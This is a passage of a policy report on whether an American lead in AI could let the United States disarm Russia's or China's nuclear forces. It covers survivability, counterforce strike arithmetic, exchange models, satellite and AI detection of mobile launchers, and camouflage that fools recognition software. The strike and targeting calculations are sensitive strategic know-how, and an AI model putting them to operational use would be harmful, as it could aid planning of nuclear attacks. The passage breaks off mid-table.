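# Whether a United States lead in AI would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents

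## Nuclear deterrence and the three largest arsenals

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China have the three largest nuclear arsenals, and the leaders of each count on the other two believing that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. Some analysts argue that a large American lead in artificial intelligence (AI) could leave Russia and China unable to retaliate, by helping the United States find and destroy their weapons before anyone could fire them. To judge this argument, one has to know what allows a nuclear force to survive an attack, which varies by weapon and country.

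### Deterrence by retaliation

A threat to retaliate is credible only if the weapons behind it would survive an attack. Even a large missile force would not make the threat credible if a rival could destroy all of it on the ground. Strategists therefore care less about the size of an arsenal than about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an American missile submarine carries about 90 warheads on average, so a single submarine at sea during a surprise attack could still destroy dozens of cities even if every base at home had been lost.

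When two rivals both have this capability, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction. In an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia today, for example, both countries would lose their major cities no matter which fired first. Neither government can gain by starting such a war, and neither has to hurry in a crisis, since its weapons would survive an attack. If one side loses the capability, both have a reason to strike early, because the stronger side might avoid retaliation and the weaker side might lose any weapons it does not use. Analysts use the term first-strike stability for the safer condition, in which neither side gains enough by attacking first to be tempted.

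Much of military planners' work goes into counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. For example, an American warhead is a counterforce weapon when aimed at a missile silo in the Chinese desert but not when aimed at Shanghai. American targeting has long concentrated on nuclear and other military targets.

The modest aim of counterforce is damage limitation, which means reducing the retaliation an opponent could inflict without eliminating it. If an American strike left Russia able to hit twenty American cities instead of two hundred, that would be damage limitation, but retaliation against twenty cities would still be the worst disaster in American history. A much more ambitious aim is a disarming strike, which would leave the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage.

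A state under attack can also launch its missiles before the incoming ones land. This policy, called launch on warning, means firing as soon as sensors indicate an attack. A missile from Wyoming takes roughly half an hour to reach Russia, for instance, and in that time Russian crews could launch the missiles from the silos the Americans were targeting.

### Hardening, hiding and quick launch

States protect nuclear weapons by making them hard to destroy, making them hard to find, or getting them into the air before an attack hits. Most forces combine these methods.

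Hardening is used mainly for silos, the reinforced underground shafts that hold land-based missiles. A silo cannot move, and anyone with access to commercial satellite pictures can find it. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, map the individual silos in China's new fields. At Yumen, in Gansu province, they count 120 silos about three kilometres apart, spread over about 1,110 square kilometres. A warhead has to land close to a reinforced silo to destroy it, and the silos are too far apart for one warhead to destroy two.

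Silos protect missiles mainly by forcing an attacker to use many warheads. The United States has 450 silos, so an attacker who assigned two warheads to each, to allow for misses and duds, would need 900. That is about half of Russia's deployed strategic warheads and more than China has in total. The silos' concrete gives somewhat less protection as missiles become more accurate. According to American budget documents, the upgraded Trident, the missile on American submarines, has "hard target kill capability", meaning that it can destroy silos.

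A mobile launcher is a truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile. It survives by moving about and staying out of sight, and would not last long if an attacker knew where it was. China keeps launchers in tunnels dispersed through large mountain areas, and Kristensen and colleagues conclude that even a large nuclear adversary could not stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles. They treat this as settled, but it is the sort of judgement that the argument about AI calls into question. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia has also given at least five of its mobile missile divisions a laser system called Peresvet to cover their movements, possibly by blinding spy satellites.

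Missile submarines also rely on hiding. Seawater blocks light and radar, so an enemy must mostly listen for them. A quiet submarine is the hardest nuclear weapon to find in deep water, but one of the easiest in port. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed China's entire fleet of missile submarines docked, four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard in the north. Truck-mounted launchers parked in garages at known bases are not hidden either. How well these forces would survive an attack therefore depends on how many launchers and submarines are out at the time, and how much notice their crews get.

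Bombers depend on warning of an attack more than anything else. They sit on long, visible runways and survive by scattering or taking off before the missiles arrive. American crews practise moving between small airfields, some of them in Canada, so that an enemy would have to hit more places. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used cheap, non-nuclear drones to destroy seven Russian Tu-95 bombers parked in the open at two air bases.

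Launching before an attack lands can also save missiles in silos, which makes up for much of the protection that hardened silos no longer provide. Russia's silo and submarine missiles are ready to launch within minutes, and the deterrence policy it published in 2024 lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the grounds for using nuclear weapons. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American. The drawback of launching quickly is that sensors can be wrong, the people reading them have only minutes to decide, and a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

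China traditionally stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, some in regional depots and some in a hardened central store in the Qinling mountains. Its forces would move through six stages of alert before a launch. This posture makes sense if a nuclear attack would come only after weeks of rising tension, which would give China time to bring warheads and missiles together, but it looks more fragile if an attack might come without such notice.

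The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards what Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike", their version of launch on warning. It cites the new silos and a small but growing set of early-warning satellites. In an exercise in November 2021, umpires told a Chinese launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious than the Pentagon, because the same equipment and training would also serve a country that wanted to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis without firing on warning. They also point out that the report of the exercise did not make clear whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

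These protections do little good if the order to fire never arrives. The people, sensors, links and procedures that detect an attack and carry launch orders are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Russia maintains three missiles at Yurya that carry no warheads and, as far as outsiders can tell, are meant to transmit launch codes if the ordinary channels fail.

### The forces in 2026

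The Nuclear Notebook, a series that researchers at the Federation of American Scientists write for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is the most widely used public count of the world's nuclear weapons. The table draws on its 2026 reports on American, Russian and Chinese weapons, all three by Kristensen and Korda.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
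| Warheads on missiles or at air bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 450 (400 loaded) | 126 in use | 343 (many probably empty) |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |

Some of these estimates are better supported than others. The American government disclosed a stockpile of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, so the estimate for the United States can be compared with a fairly recent official figure. Russia last released data on its deployed forces in September 2022, and New START, the treaty that required it to do so, expired in February 2026. Still, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Current status* (2026), a separate count, also lists 198 mobile launchers, but only 112 silo missiles.

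China's arsenal is the hardest of the three to estimate. Its government publishes no totals, and analysts infer part of its mobile force from the number of garages at missile bases. The Pentagon has put the Chinese stockpile in the low 600s. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce that number only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, but they have not been able to confirm from commercial satellite images that those silos are loaded.

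The table also leaves out some weapons. The United States and Russia each have around 60 bombers with nuclear missions, and China has about 20 with shorter range. China also has about 300 truck launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can reach Japan and the American island of Guam but not the American mainland. Perhaps a third of these launchers have a nuclear role.

The United States has no mobile launchers, and that zero in the table matters more to the argument about AI than the totals do. A congressional commission proposed in 2023 that the country consider building some road-mobile launchers, but it has not built any so far. All its land-based missiles are in fixed silos. Its deterrent is secure because of its submarine fleet, which carries about 970 of its 1,770 deployed warheads.

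Eight of those submarines sail from Washington State into the Pacific and six from Georgia into the Atlantic, all directly into open ocean. Eight to ten are usually at sea. Kristensen and colleagues put the range of their missiles at more than 12,000 kilometres, so the submarines can stay far from any hostile coast and still reach their targets. An enemy who wanted to disarm the United States would have to find every submarine on patrol in both oceans at about the same time.

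Russia and China, by contrast, rely for much of their ability to retaliate on missiles carried by trucks that an enemy would have to find. Russia keeps 198 of its 324 nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles on trucks. China's 132 mobile launchers can carry 188 of the roughly 410 warheads assigned to its intercontinental missiles, and that share was larger before it began digging new silo fields in 2020.

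Russia and China also keep their missile submarines closer to home than the United States does. Russia's operate from the Kola Peninsula in the Arctic and from Kamchatka in the Pacific, and since the later Cold War the navy has kept most of them in defended waters nearby, chiefly the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. China's are noisy by American and Russian standards, and in a war China would probably hold them in a protected "bastion", either the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea in the north. Their missiles can reach only the north-western part of the continental United States from the Bohai, and none of it from the South China Sea. Only 72 of China's roughly 620 warheads are for submarines.

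Friendly ships, aircraft and shore bases can keep hostile forces away from a submarine that stays near home, and American submarines find it much harder to operate in a bastion than in the middle of the Pacific. But the other side then knows where to look and has a smaller area to search.

Better detection technology would therefore affect the three countries unequally. If AI made it much easier to spot missile trucks in satellite images, it would create a new worry for Russia and China but not for the United States, which has no such trucks. Better submarine detection could in principle hurt all three, but a few enclosed seas are easier to search than two oceans. The United States could benefit most from a detection technology even if its rivals had it too, and a lead of months or years would add to that advantage.

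Nuclear primacy is the ability to disarm nuclear rivals while keeping one's own forces secure. No state has had it since its rivals acquired arsenals that could survive an attack. American planners have spent decades and a great deal of money on parts of this ability without achieving the whole. Could a lead in AI give it to the United States by exposing missile trucks and submarines, disrupting the systems that transmit launch orders, and helping to shoot down missiles fired in retaliation?

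## What it would take to disarm a nuclear rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead in AI could let the United States disarm its rivals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would probably give its owner an advantage "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". He wrote that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thought a lead of a couple of years would bring "complete dominance", and that a few months might be enough.

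*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from less dramatic assumptions. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. In his view, a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. He relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to counter a weapon with what the other side spent on it. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

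### The argument in five premises

Whichever version one prefers, the argument needs most or all of the following to be true:

1. AI exposes the mobile launchers and missile submarines that Russia and China now hide.
2. AI helps the United States disrupt the command systems that would order retaliation.
3. American missile defences stop the missiles that survive and get launched.
4. All of this happens before Russia and China can adapt.
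5. Leaders in Washington could trust the result.

Exceeding one technical requirement can partly make up for falling short on another. A strong missile defence, for example, would allow a less thorough search for launchers, because it could stop a few missiles from those the search missed. But no sensor or interceptor would be enough if it arrived after the rival had adapted, or if leaders did not know whether the plan would work.

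Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are the most prominent doubters that a lead in AI would undermine nuclear deterrence. In their *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they describe three ways to undermine a rival's second-strike capability. A state could destroy the whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) so that nobody could order or carry out a launch, or build missile defences good enough that the rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

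Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will open any of these routes soon. An attacker would have to find every submarine and every launcher at about the same moment, while the defender jammed sensors and put out decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises a stronger view from the nuclear strategist Edward Geist, who argues that AI may help the hiding side more than the searching side by making military deception more effective.

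Much of the disagreement is about speed. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff in AI "could really change the calculus", because the defender's countermeasures take time to build. A paper from OpenAI offers a thought experiment, not a forecast, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. Detection technology would then overtake America's twelve planned new submarines before the last of them had gone on its first deployment. At that pace, a navy could not protect itself just by designing quieter submarines.

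### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose China had 200 missiles able to reach the United States. An American strike that left none of them usable would be complete disarmament, while one that left ten would only be damage limitation. Glaser and Fetter (2016), who examined whether the United States should seek a damage-limitation capability against China, stress that damage limitation differs fundamentally from deterrence because it is useful only once a nuclear war has begun.

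Loss (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* that a president convinced that an enemy was about to launch might still settle for a "good enough" strike to limit damage.

China could also lose confidence in its missiles even if none were destroyed. Its leaders would see American satellites and software improving but could not know how many launchers the Americans could track. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, observes that even sceptics about AI's ability to find hidden weapons concede that the people who operate nuclear forces will be less sure those forces can survive.

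Finally, one or both governments might wrongly believe that a disarming strike would work. Something like this happened in the Cold War, when American officials warned for more than ten years from 1969 that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, concluded that most published estimates of the likely American losses were probably greatly exaggerated. The Reagan administration in effect dropped the issue in 1983, reasoning that one vulnerable part of the force mattered little while the other parts were safe.

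These outcomes require very different evidence. A demonstration that software can identify a missile truck in a satellite image gives Chinese officers good reason to worry, and is perhaps a reason to think that damage limitation is getting easier, but it falls far short of showing that the United States could find every truck.

Experts disagree about what it takes to deter an attacker, and therefore about how few weapons can survive a disarming strike for it to count as a success. Press describes optimists who think that a threat to a couple of cities is enough, and pessimists who think retaliation must be both certain and enormous. He notes that nearly all nuclear-armed states have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces. China was the exception for decades. Wu explains in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that it relied on "first strike uncertainty", which means keeping an opponent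 from being confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely.

### The arithmetic of a perfect strike

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 targets and has a 98% chance of destroying each one, regardless of what happens to the others. On average, four targets would survive. The chance that none survives is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average survivors out of 200 | Chance that none survives |
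|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 98% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the chance of destroying each weapon in an arsenal of 200 from 90% to 98% would cut the expected number of survivors from twenty to four and might save many millions of lives. But the attacker would still almost certainly suffer retaliation. To have a 90% chance of destroying every weapon, it could fail only about once in every 1,900 attempts.

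An attacker can improve its chance of destroying a target by sending more warheads. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying the target and they fail independently, two have a 99% chance and three a 99.9% chance. This works quite well when most failures are duds, but it doesn't help when the attacker has the wrong location, because all the warheads will then miss.

Real failures often share a cause. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the whole attack relies on one data link, which has a 98% chance of working. The attack destroys all 200 targets if the link works and none if it fails. The average number of survivors is still four, but the chance of a perfect strike rises from 1.8% to 98%. The attacker also has a 2% chance of facing the entire enemy arsenal.

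Correlation can therefore help an attacker in theory, but it also limits what better weapons can achieve. Suppose an attacker has a 99.95% chance of destroying each target it knows about, but there is a 10% chance that it has overlooked a tunnel containing ten launchers. Its chance of a perfect strike falls from about 90% to 81%. Even flawless warheads could raise that only to 90%, because the remaining risk comes from the tunnel.

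AI could create shared failures as well as remove them. If one program sorted all the satellite images, a type of camouflage netting that fooled it in one province would probably fool it in the others. The attacker could not hold a full rehearsal to find out, and the defender would have strong reason to keep the weakness secret.

### Accuracy and the decline of the silo

Analysts usually estimate the result of a strike with an exchange model, which calculates how many weapons would survive on each side. The main inputs are the number of targets, how much blast they can withstand, and the accuracy, explosive power and reliability of the attacking warheads. Leitenberg surveyed more than forty such models from the Cold War. He warned that their results varied enormously, because nobody knew how missiles would perform when hundreds flew at once or whether the attacked state would launch its own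 before they landed.

The most influential recent model comes from *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press 2006), which used it to argue that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy. Lieber and Press tested a strike on Russia because it was the hardest case. They later recalled in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that the kind of model that had shown a stalemate in the Cold War now suggested that the United States could destroy even Russia's large arsenal. But the result depended on surprise, and they thought a strike on a Russian force already on alert would probably fail.

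Their argument rests largely on accuracy. Engineers measure it by the median miss distance, known as circular error probable or CEP: half of all warheads land closer to the target than this distance and half land farther away. If R is the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, the standard formula for the chance that a working warhead destroys it is

1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R and the CEP are equal, the chance is 50%. Halving the CEP raises it to about 94%. Getting the same improvement from a bigger bomb would take eight times the yield, because the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the yield.

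Press gives figures for the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, assuming 335-kiloton warheads and a Russian silo that can withstand 3,000 pounds of pressure per square inch. In 1985, when the missile's CEP was 183 metres, two warheads had about a 79% chance of destroying the silo. With a CEP of about 120 metres, they have about a 96% chance. Submarine missiles have improved even more. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of a 2017 article by Lieber and Press, a single submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now.

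Better accuracy also reduces fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects another heading for the same target. Cold War planners had to assume that many warheads would explode too far away to destroy the silo but close enough to ruin the next attempt. Modern warheads that fail are mostly duds, which do not explode and so do not interfere with later warheads. Press concludes that attackers can now send three or more warheads at a target instead of two.

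Lieber and Press are right that a silo offers much less protection than it once did. But a 96% chance of destroying each silo is still far too low for a perfect strike. Against the 126 silos Russia has in use, it would leave about five missiles on average, with less than a 1% chance of leaving none. Sending four warheads to each silo would raise the chance of leaving none to roughly 80% if failures were independent, but it would use 504 of America's 1,770 deployed warheads.

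The failures might well not be independent, because the calculation depends on guesses about how strong Russian silos are. In Leitenberg's example, a moderately accurate missile could threaten a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch but would probably be useless against one built to withstand 2,000. If American analysts had underestimated the strength of one silo design, they would be wrong about every silo of that design, and extra warheads would help less than calculated.

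The evidence about hidden weapons is weaker. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, broadly accepts the trends that Lieber and Press identify, but notes that secrecy forced them to rely on Cold War data for submarines. For mobile launchers, they relied mainly on an analysis of how well sensors could watch North Korea's roads, and they acknowledged in a footnote that the results did not carry over directly to Russia or China. Their case is strongest for silos, where AI has least to add because the locations are already known.

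### Models of a strike on China

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing calculated what China could have fired back after a Soviet attack in 1984 and after American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in these cases, and inferred that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence. His latest case predates China's new silo fields by a decade. In *Hope Springs Eternal* (2017), Milne made similar calculations for the United States and China and found that each could still devastate the other, although the United States might be able to reduce its losses under some conditions.

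The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, has since published an update built on Wu's model. The update, *Is the Hunt Back On?*, estimates that none of China's silo missiles would currently survive an American strike with submarine-launched warheads. Even if China filled its new silo fields with armed missiles over the next decade, only two or three would be expected to survive.

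If the failures were independent, an average of two or three surviving missiles would imply only about a 5% to 14% chance that none survived. Even one missile that got through could kill hundreds of thousands of people or more.

In the CSIS calculation, how many of China's mobile launchers survive an attack depends heavily on their alert level. The calculation follows Wu in assuming that China would move its launchers in a crisis from known garrisons to underground sites, which would give American sensors several chances to spot them. Few would survive an attack in peacetime. If a larger Chinese force were on high alert in the 2030s, up to 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads might survive, assuming that American surveillance continues to improve. Each warhead would have a yield of 425 kilotons, nearly thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

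CSIS also doubts that the United States could spare the weapons. If it held back half its deployed warheads to deter Russia, it would have 885 left. Aiming two at each of China's 343 silos would use 686, leaving about 200 to cover all the garrisons, tunnels, submarine bases, airfields and command posts in the country. It could use non-nuclear missiles against some of these targets, but many of those missiles would lack the range to reach silos deep inside China, and a war over Taiwan might already have used up the stock.

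The model suggests that the United States could considerably limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack, especially if it struck first by surprise. It does not show that a disarming strike would work, and its detection rates for mobile launchers are assumptions. Far fewer launchers would survive if AI doubled those rates, and far more would survive if Chinese decoys halved them.

### How launch on warning changes the results

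All these silo calculations assume that the missiles are still in the silos when the warheads arrive. If China or Russia launched on warning, even the most accurate warheads would hit empty silos. CSIS finds that a reliable system for launching under attack would give China's new silos a value they otherwise lack, but it counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites so far.

For an attacker, launch on warning is the most dangerous kind of shared failure. If an American planner puts the chance of Russia launching in time at 20%, the chance of a perfect strike cannot exceed 80%, however good American weapons become. If Russia does launch in time, the United States will face the whole silo force, including many missiles that carry several warheads each, rather than five surviving silo missiles.

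An attacker could try to shorten the warning time by firing submarine missiles on a low, flat path. Pimpale notes that such a missile could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, a third of the flight time of a missile launched from the American Midwest. But the submarines would have to come close to their targets, and Russian silo crews might still have time to launch.

A disarming strike also has to work against every type of weapon within the same short period. Press points out that an attack on mobile forces may take time to unfold, which would give warning of a broader attack. If the United States began sinking Russian submarines before its warheads reached the silos, the silo crews might launch, but if it waited until the warheads had landed, the submarines might fire.

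### North Korea, China and Russia

North Korea is the easiest of the three to disarm. It has a small arsenal, no missile submarines on regular patrol, and only about one-eightieth of China's land area to hide its launchers in. Even before AI, North Korea could not be sure that its long-range missiles would survive an American attack.

This does not mean the United States could be sure of destroying them. Loss worked through a fictional North Korean crisis and concluded that AI could help find launchers but could not give leaders certainty. Part of the objection was about the limits of image recognition in 2019, and the technology has improved greatly since. The rest still holds, because software cannot recognise a launcher that no sensor has photographed.

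A state that could disarm a nuclear rival might also choose not to. Ludvik found that strong states had considered disarming strikes on small nuclear powers in several past crises but had never carried one out. One reason was the damage the weaker side could do with conventional weapons. North Korean artillery, for example, could still hit Seoul even if every North Korean nuclear warhead were gone.

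China is much harder to disarm than it was when Lieber and Press published their first model. China then had only about twenty missiles that could reach the American mainland. Lieber and Press described its modernisation as "glacial" and expected the balance to keep shifting towards the United States. American warheads did become more accurate, but China has since built hundreds of launchers for intercontinental missiles. Its deterrent is still weak against a surprise attack in peacetime, which is the least likely way for a nuclear war to begin. It is fairly strong after a few days or weeks of crisis, when dozens of launchers could be in tunnels or on the road.

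Russia's deterrent is the most secure of the three. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes a force able to deliver hundreds of warheads against the United States. Lieber and Press identified a real weakness in 2006, when many Russian forces were old and seldom left their bases, but even then a strike would have needed complete surprise. If the United States destroyed 95% of Russia's 198 mobile launchers today, about ten would survive, most of them with missiles that can carry several warheads. The United States would also have to destroy every submarine at sea and reach the silos before Russia ordered a launch.

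## Finding mobile missiles on land

To destroy a missile truck, an attacker has to detect it, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it, pass its position to a weapon, and hit it before it drives away. The launcher survives if any step fails. The United States would have to complete all five steps against nearly all of Russia's 198 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, or China's 132, at about the same time.

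The best-known attempt to find mobile missiles on land went badly. In January 1991, soon after an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq, Iraqi crews in the western desert started firing Scud missiles at Tel Aviv from trucks. The coalition diverted hundreds of strike sorties to look for the launchers, which Breaking Defense, a military news site, calls a "largely fruitless effort". Coalition aircraft could fly over the desert almost at will, which they could not do over Siberia or western China.

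The coalition had no constellations of radar satellites, though, and no software to search the images. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) argues that technology is making the United States and others increasingly able to attack even mobile nuclear forces.

### Detecting a truck from orbit

Aircraft cannot patrol over Russia or China in peacetime, so the search has to start with satellites. Satellite cameras are of limited use because they need daylight and a clear sky. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that the two coincide only about 30% of the time over land. Using a year of hourly weather data for four American nuclear bases, the paper also found that satellite cameras could have seen all four at once for only 64 of the 8,760 hours.

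Radar works at night and through cloud, and one satellite can use it to look for both parked and moving vehicles. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) helps find parked vehicles by combining echoes collected along the satellite's path into a detailed picture. Ground moving target indication picks out moving vehicles because motion towards or away from the satellite slightly changes the frequency of the echo.

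Cost used to be the main obstacle. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20% to 40% of the time. Raising that share to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion.

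Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. ICEYE, a Finnish company, builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each one surveys about a hundredth as much ground as a large satellite. Covering as much ground as the 21 large satellites would therefore take about 2,100 small ones. These would cost $10 billion to $21 billion, less than the large ones would have cost to build. This comparison is rough, because a radar with a small antenna is worse at picking out slow vehicles.

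The American government has been trying since 1998 to build satellites that can track vehicles on the ground. The first programme, Discoverer II, was to have 24 satellites, but Congress ended it in 2000 (Li, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, 2007). Its successor's launch was delayed from 2008 to 2015, and the system never flew. Pimpale reports in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States is now developing satellites to replace JSTARS, a radar aircraft that tracked ground vehicles. The first launches are planned for 2028. The number of satellites and their resolution are classified.

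Until then, Pimpale estimates, radar satellites pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. Between passes, they collect no images of the region for AI to search. AI can search the images they do collect much faster than human analysts can. It could also do some of the work on board, so that the satellite could send less data to the ground, and it may make satellites cheaper to design and build.

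### Telling a launcher from other trucks

Even a very low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real targets. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of a program that mistakes one in 10,000 ordinary vehicles for a launcher. If there are a million other vehicles for every launcher, the program will flag about 100 false targets for each real one. For China's 132 launchers, that would mean about 13,000 false targets, more than seven times the number of warheads the United States has deployed.

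AI probably helps most with finding mobile missiles on land, because a program can combine many kinds of evidence about the same vehicle. A dummy launcher might look right on radar but give off no engine heat. Satellites can also locate radio transmitters by comparing signals received at several points in orbit. A vehicle's recent movements matter too, since a truck that left a missile base an hour ago is more likely to be a launcher than one that left a cement works.

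Early attempts at automatic recognition were poor. In a test reported in 2021, an American Air Force program was right about 25% of the time, although it estimated its own accuracy at 90%. It had learned to recognise a missile seen from a slanting angle and failed when the view was nearly vertical. Loss and Joseph Johnson, as summarised in War on the Rocks, also object that there are few pictures of nuclear launchers to learn from, compared with pictures of commercial trucks.

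Both problems look less serious in 2026. Recognition software is much better, and engineers can generate training pictures from a computer model of a launcher. The remaining problem is that an enemy may try to fool the program. Researchers have often found that an image altered to deceive one recognition program also deceives others, so China could develop a disguise against its own software that might also work on America's. In 2020 a team defeated 13 proposed defences against such tricks. Researchers know of no universal defence or universal attack.

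A sensible defender would save its best disguises for a war, leaving the attacker little time to learn to recognise them. During the 1991 Gulf War, Scuds broke up as they fell and confused the American Patriot missile defence system. Engineers had to modify its software eleven times, but a disarming strike would be over before they could make even one such change.

The defender can also make real launchers resemble ordinary trucks. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked identical to a common articulated truck. Fetter and Sankaran believe that even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of such trucks on Soviet roads. Li, a physicist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, estimated from photographs that the launcher for China's DF-31 missile was 18 metres long and weighed about 56 tonnes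 when loaded, close to the limits for ordinary Chinese trucks. He suspected that China had made the missile smaller so that it could use normal roads.

### Keeping track

If a satellite detects a launcher leaving its garage and the system then tracks it continuously, the software has to identify it only once. American planners called this tracking a target from "birth to death". According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Lieber and Press assumed less complete tracking, by satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes with help from drones and other sensors. Between passes, a launcher travelling at 40 km/h can drive 16 kilometres and join the traffic on another road.

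Even if continuous coverage closed that gap, radar could still lose a truck. Li worked through the geometry for a planned American system of 21 satellites. A row of three-storey buildings beside the road would block about three-quarters of the angles from which the radar could detect a launcher, and an avenue of trees would block nearly all of them. A launcher driving at right angles to the radar's line of sight would vanish from the display of moving targets for 36 to 100 seconds, long enough to travel 200 to 560 metres at 20 km/h. If it vanished at a busy junction, the radar could not distinguish it from the other trucks that emerged.

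AI could help distinguish a missile launcher from other trucks at a road junction. A program could compare the trucks' sizes and routes and follow several candidates until it could identify the launcher. It could do little to find a launcher hidden by trees.

Li also calculated what would happen if China put a simple flat-sided cover over the launcher to deflect radar waves. He started from a launcher that reflects as much radar as an object with an area of 10 square metres:

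| Apparent size on radar | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
| 10 m² | 21 |
| 2 m² | 50 |
| 0.2 m² | 200 |
| 0.01 m² (theoretical limit) | 2,139 |

In 2007 Li thought that even 50 satellites would be too expensive. That part of his argument is weaker now, since SpaceX alone had more than 5,800 working Starlink communication satellites by April 2024. But his radars were much more powerful than ICEYE's, so it would take many more than 200 small satellites to match 200 of his.

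In *Hide and Seek* (2021), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald modelled both sides of the contest between mobile missile launchers and the radar satellites searching for them. He designed satellite constellations and ran repeated simulations to see how often they would detect a launcher. He also worked out how uncertain the searcher would be about each launcher's position, and how many warheads it would take to cover the possible positions. Tracking required at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. MacDonald concluded that radar satellites were still unlikely to threaten mobile missiles much, because the defender could defeat the satellites with countermeasures that were cheap or already available.

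Cost is a weaker reason for that conclusion than countermeasures are. If AI cut the price of military hardware tenfold, as Pimpale expects, the cost would fall from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, which the United States could easily afford. The countermeasures would still work, and AI might make some of them cheaper too.

In 2018, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation reported on workshops they had held with nuclear and AI experts. Some participants expected AI to expose mobile missiles, while others thought an enemy would find ways to fool or sabotage it. Progress in AI since then has made the first view more plausible but has not refuted the second.

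### How far a launcher can drive

Suppose all this works, and an American satellite finds a launcher on the road. The launcher keeps moving while computers process the picture, officers send the position to a missile crew, and the missile flies. If its speed is v and the time between the picture and the explosion is t, it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π(vt)²

This example assumes a launcher moving at 40 km/h and a fast strike, with a submarine missile arriving in 12 minutes. Li allows 14 minutes for a missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away, and a minute or two less from closer in. He calculates that a 100-kiloton explosion would destroy a typical mobile launcher within 2.875 kilometres, an area of about 26 square kilometres. Circles leave gaps when laid side by side, so he counts only about 16.5 square kilometres per warhead when an attacker has to cover a whole area.

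| Processing delay | Distance the launcher could drive | Area to cover | Warheads needed for the whole area | Warheads needed if there is only one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
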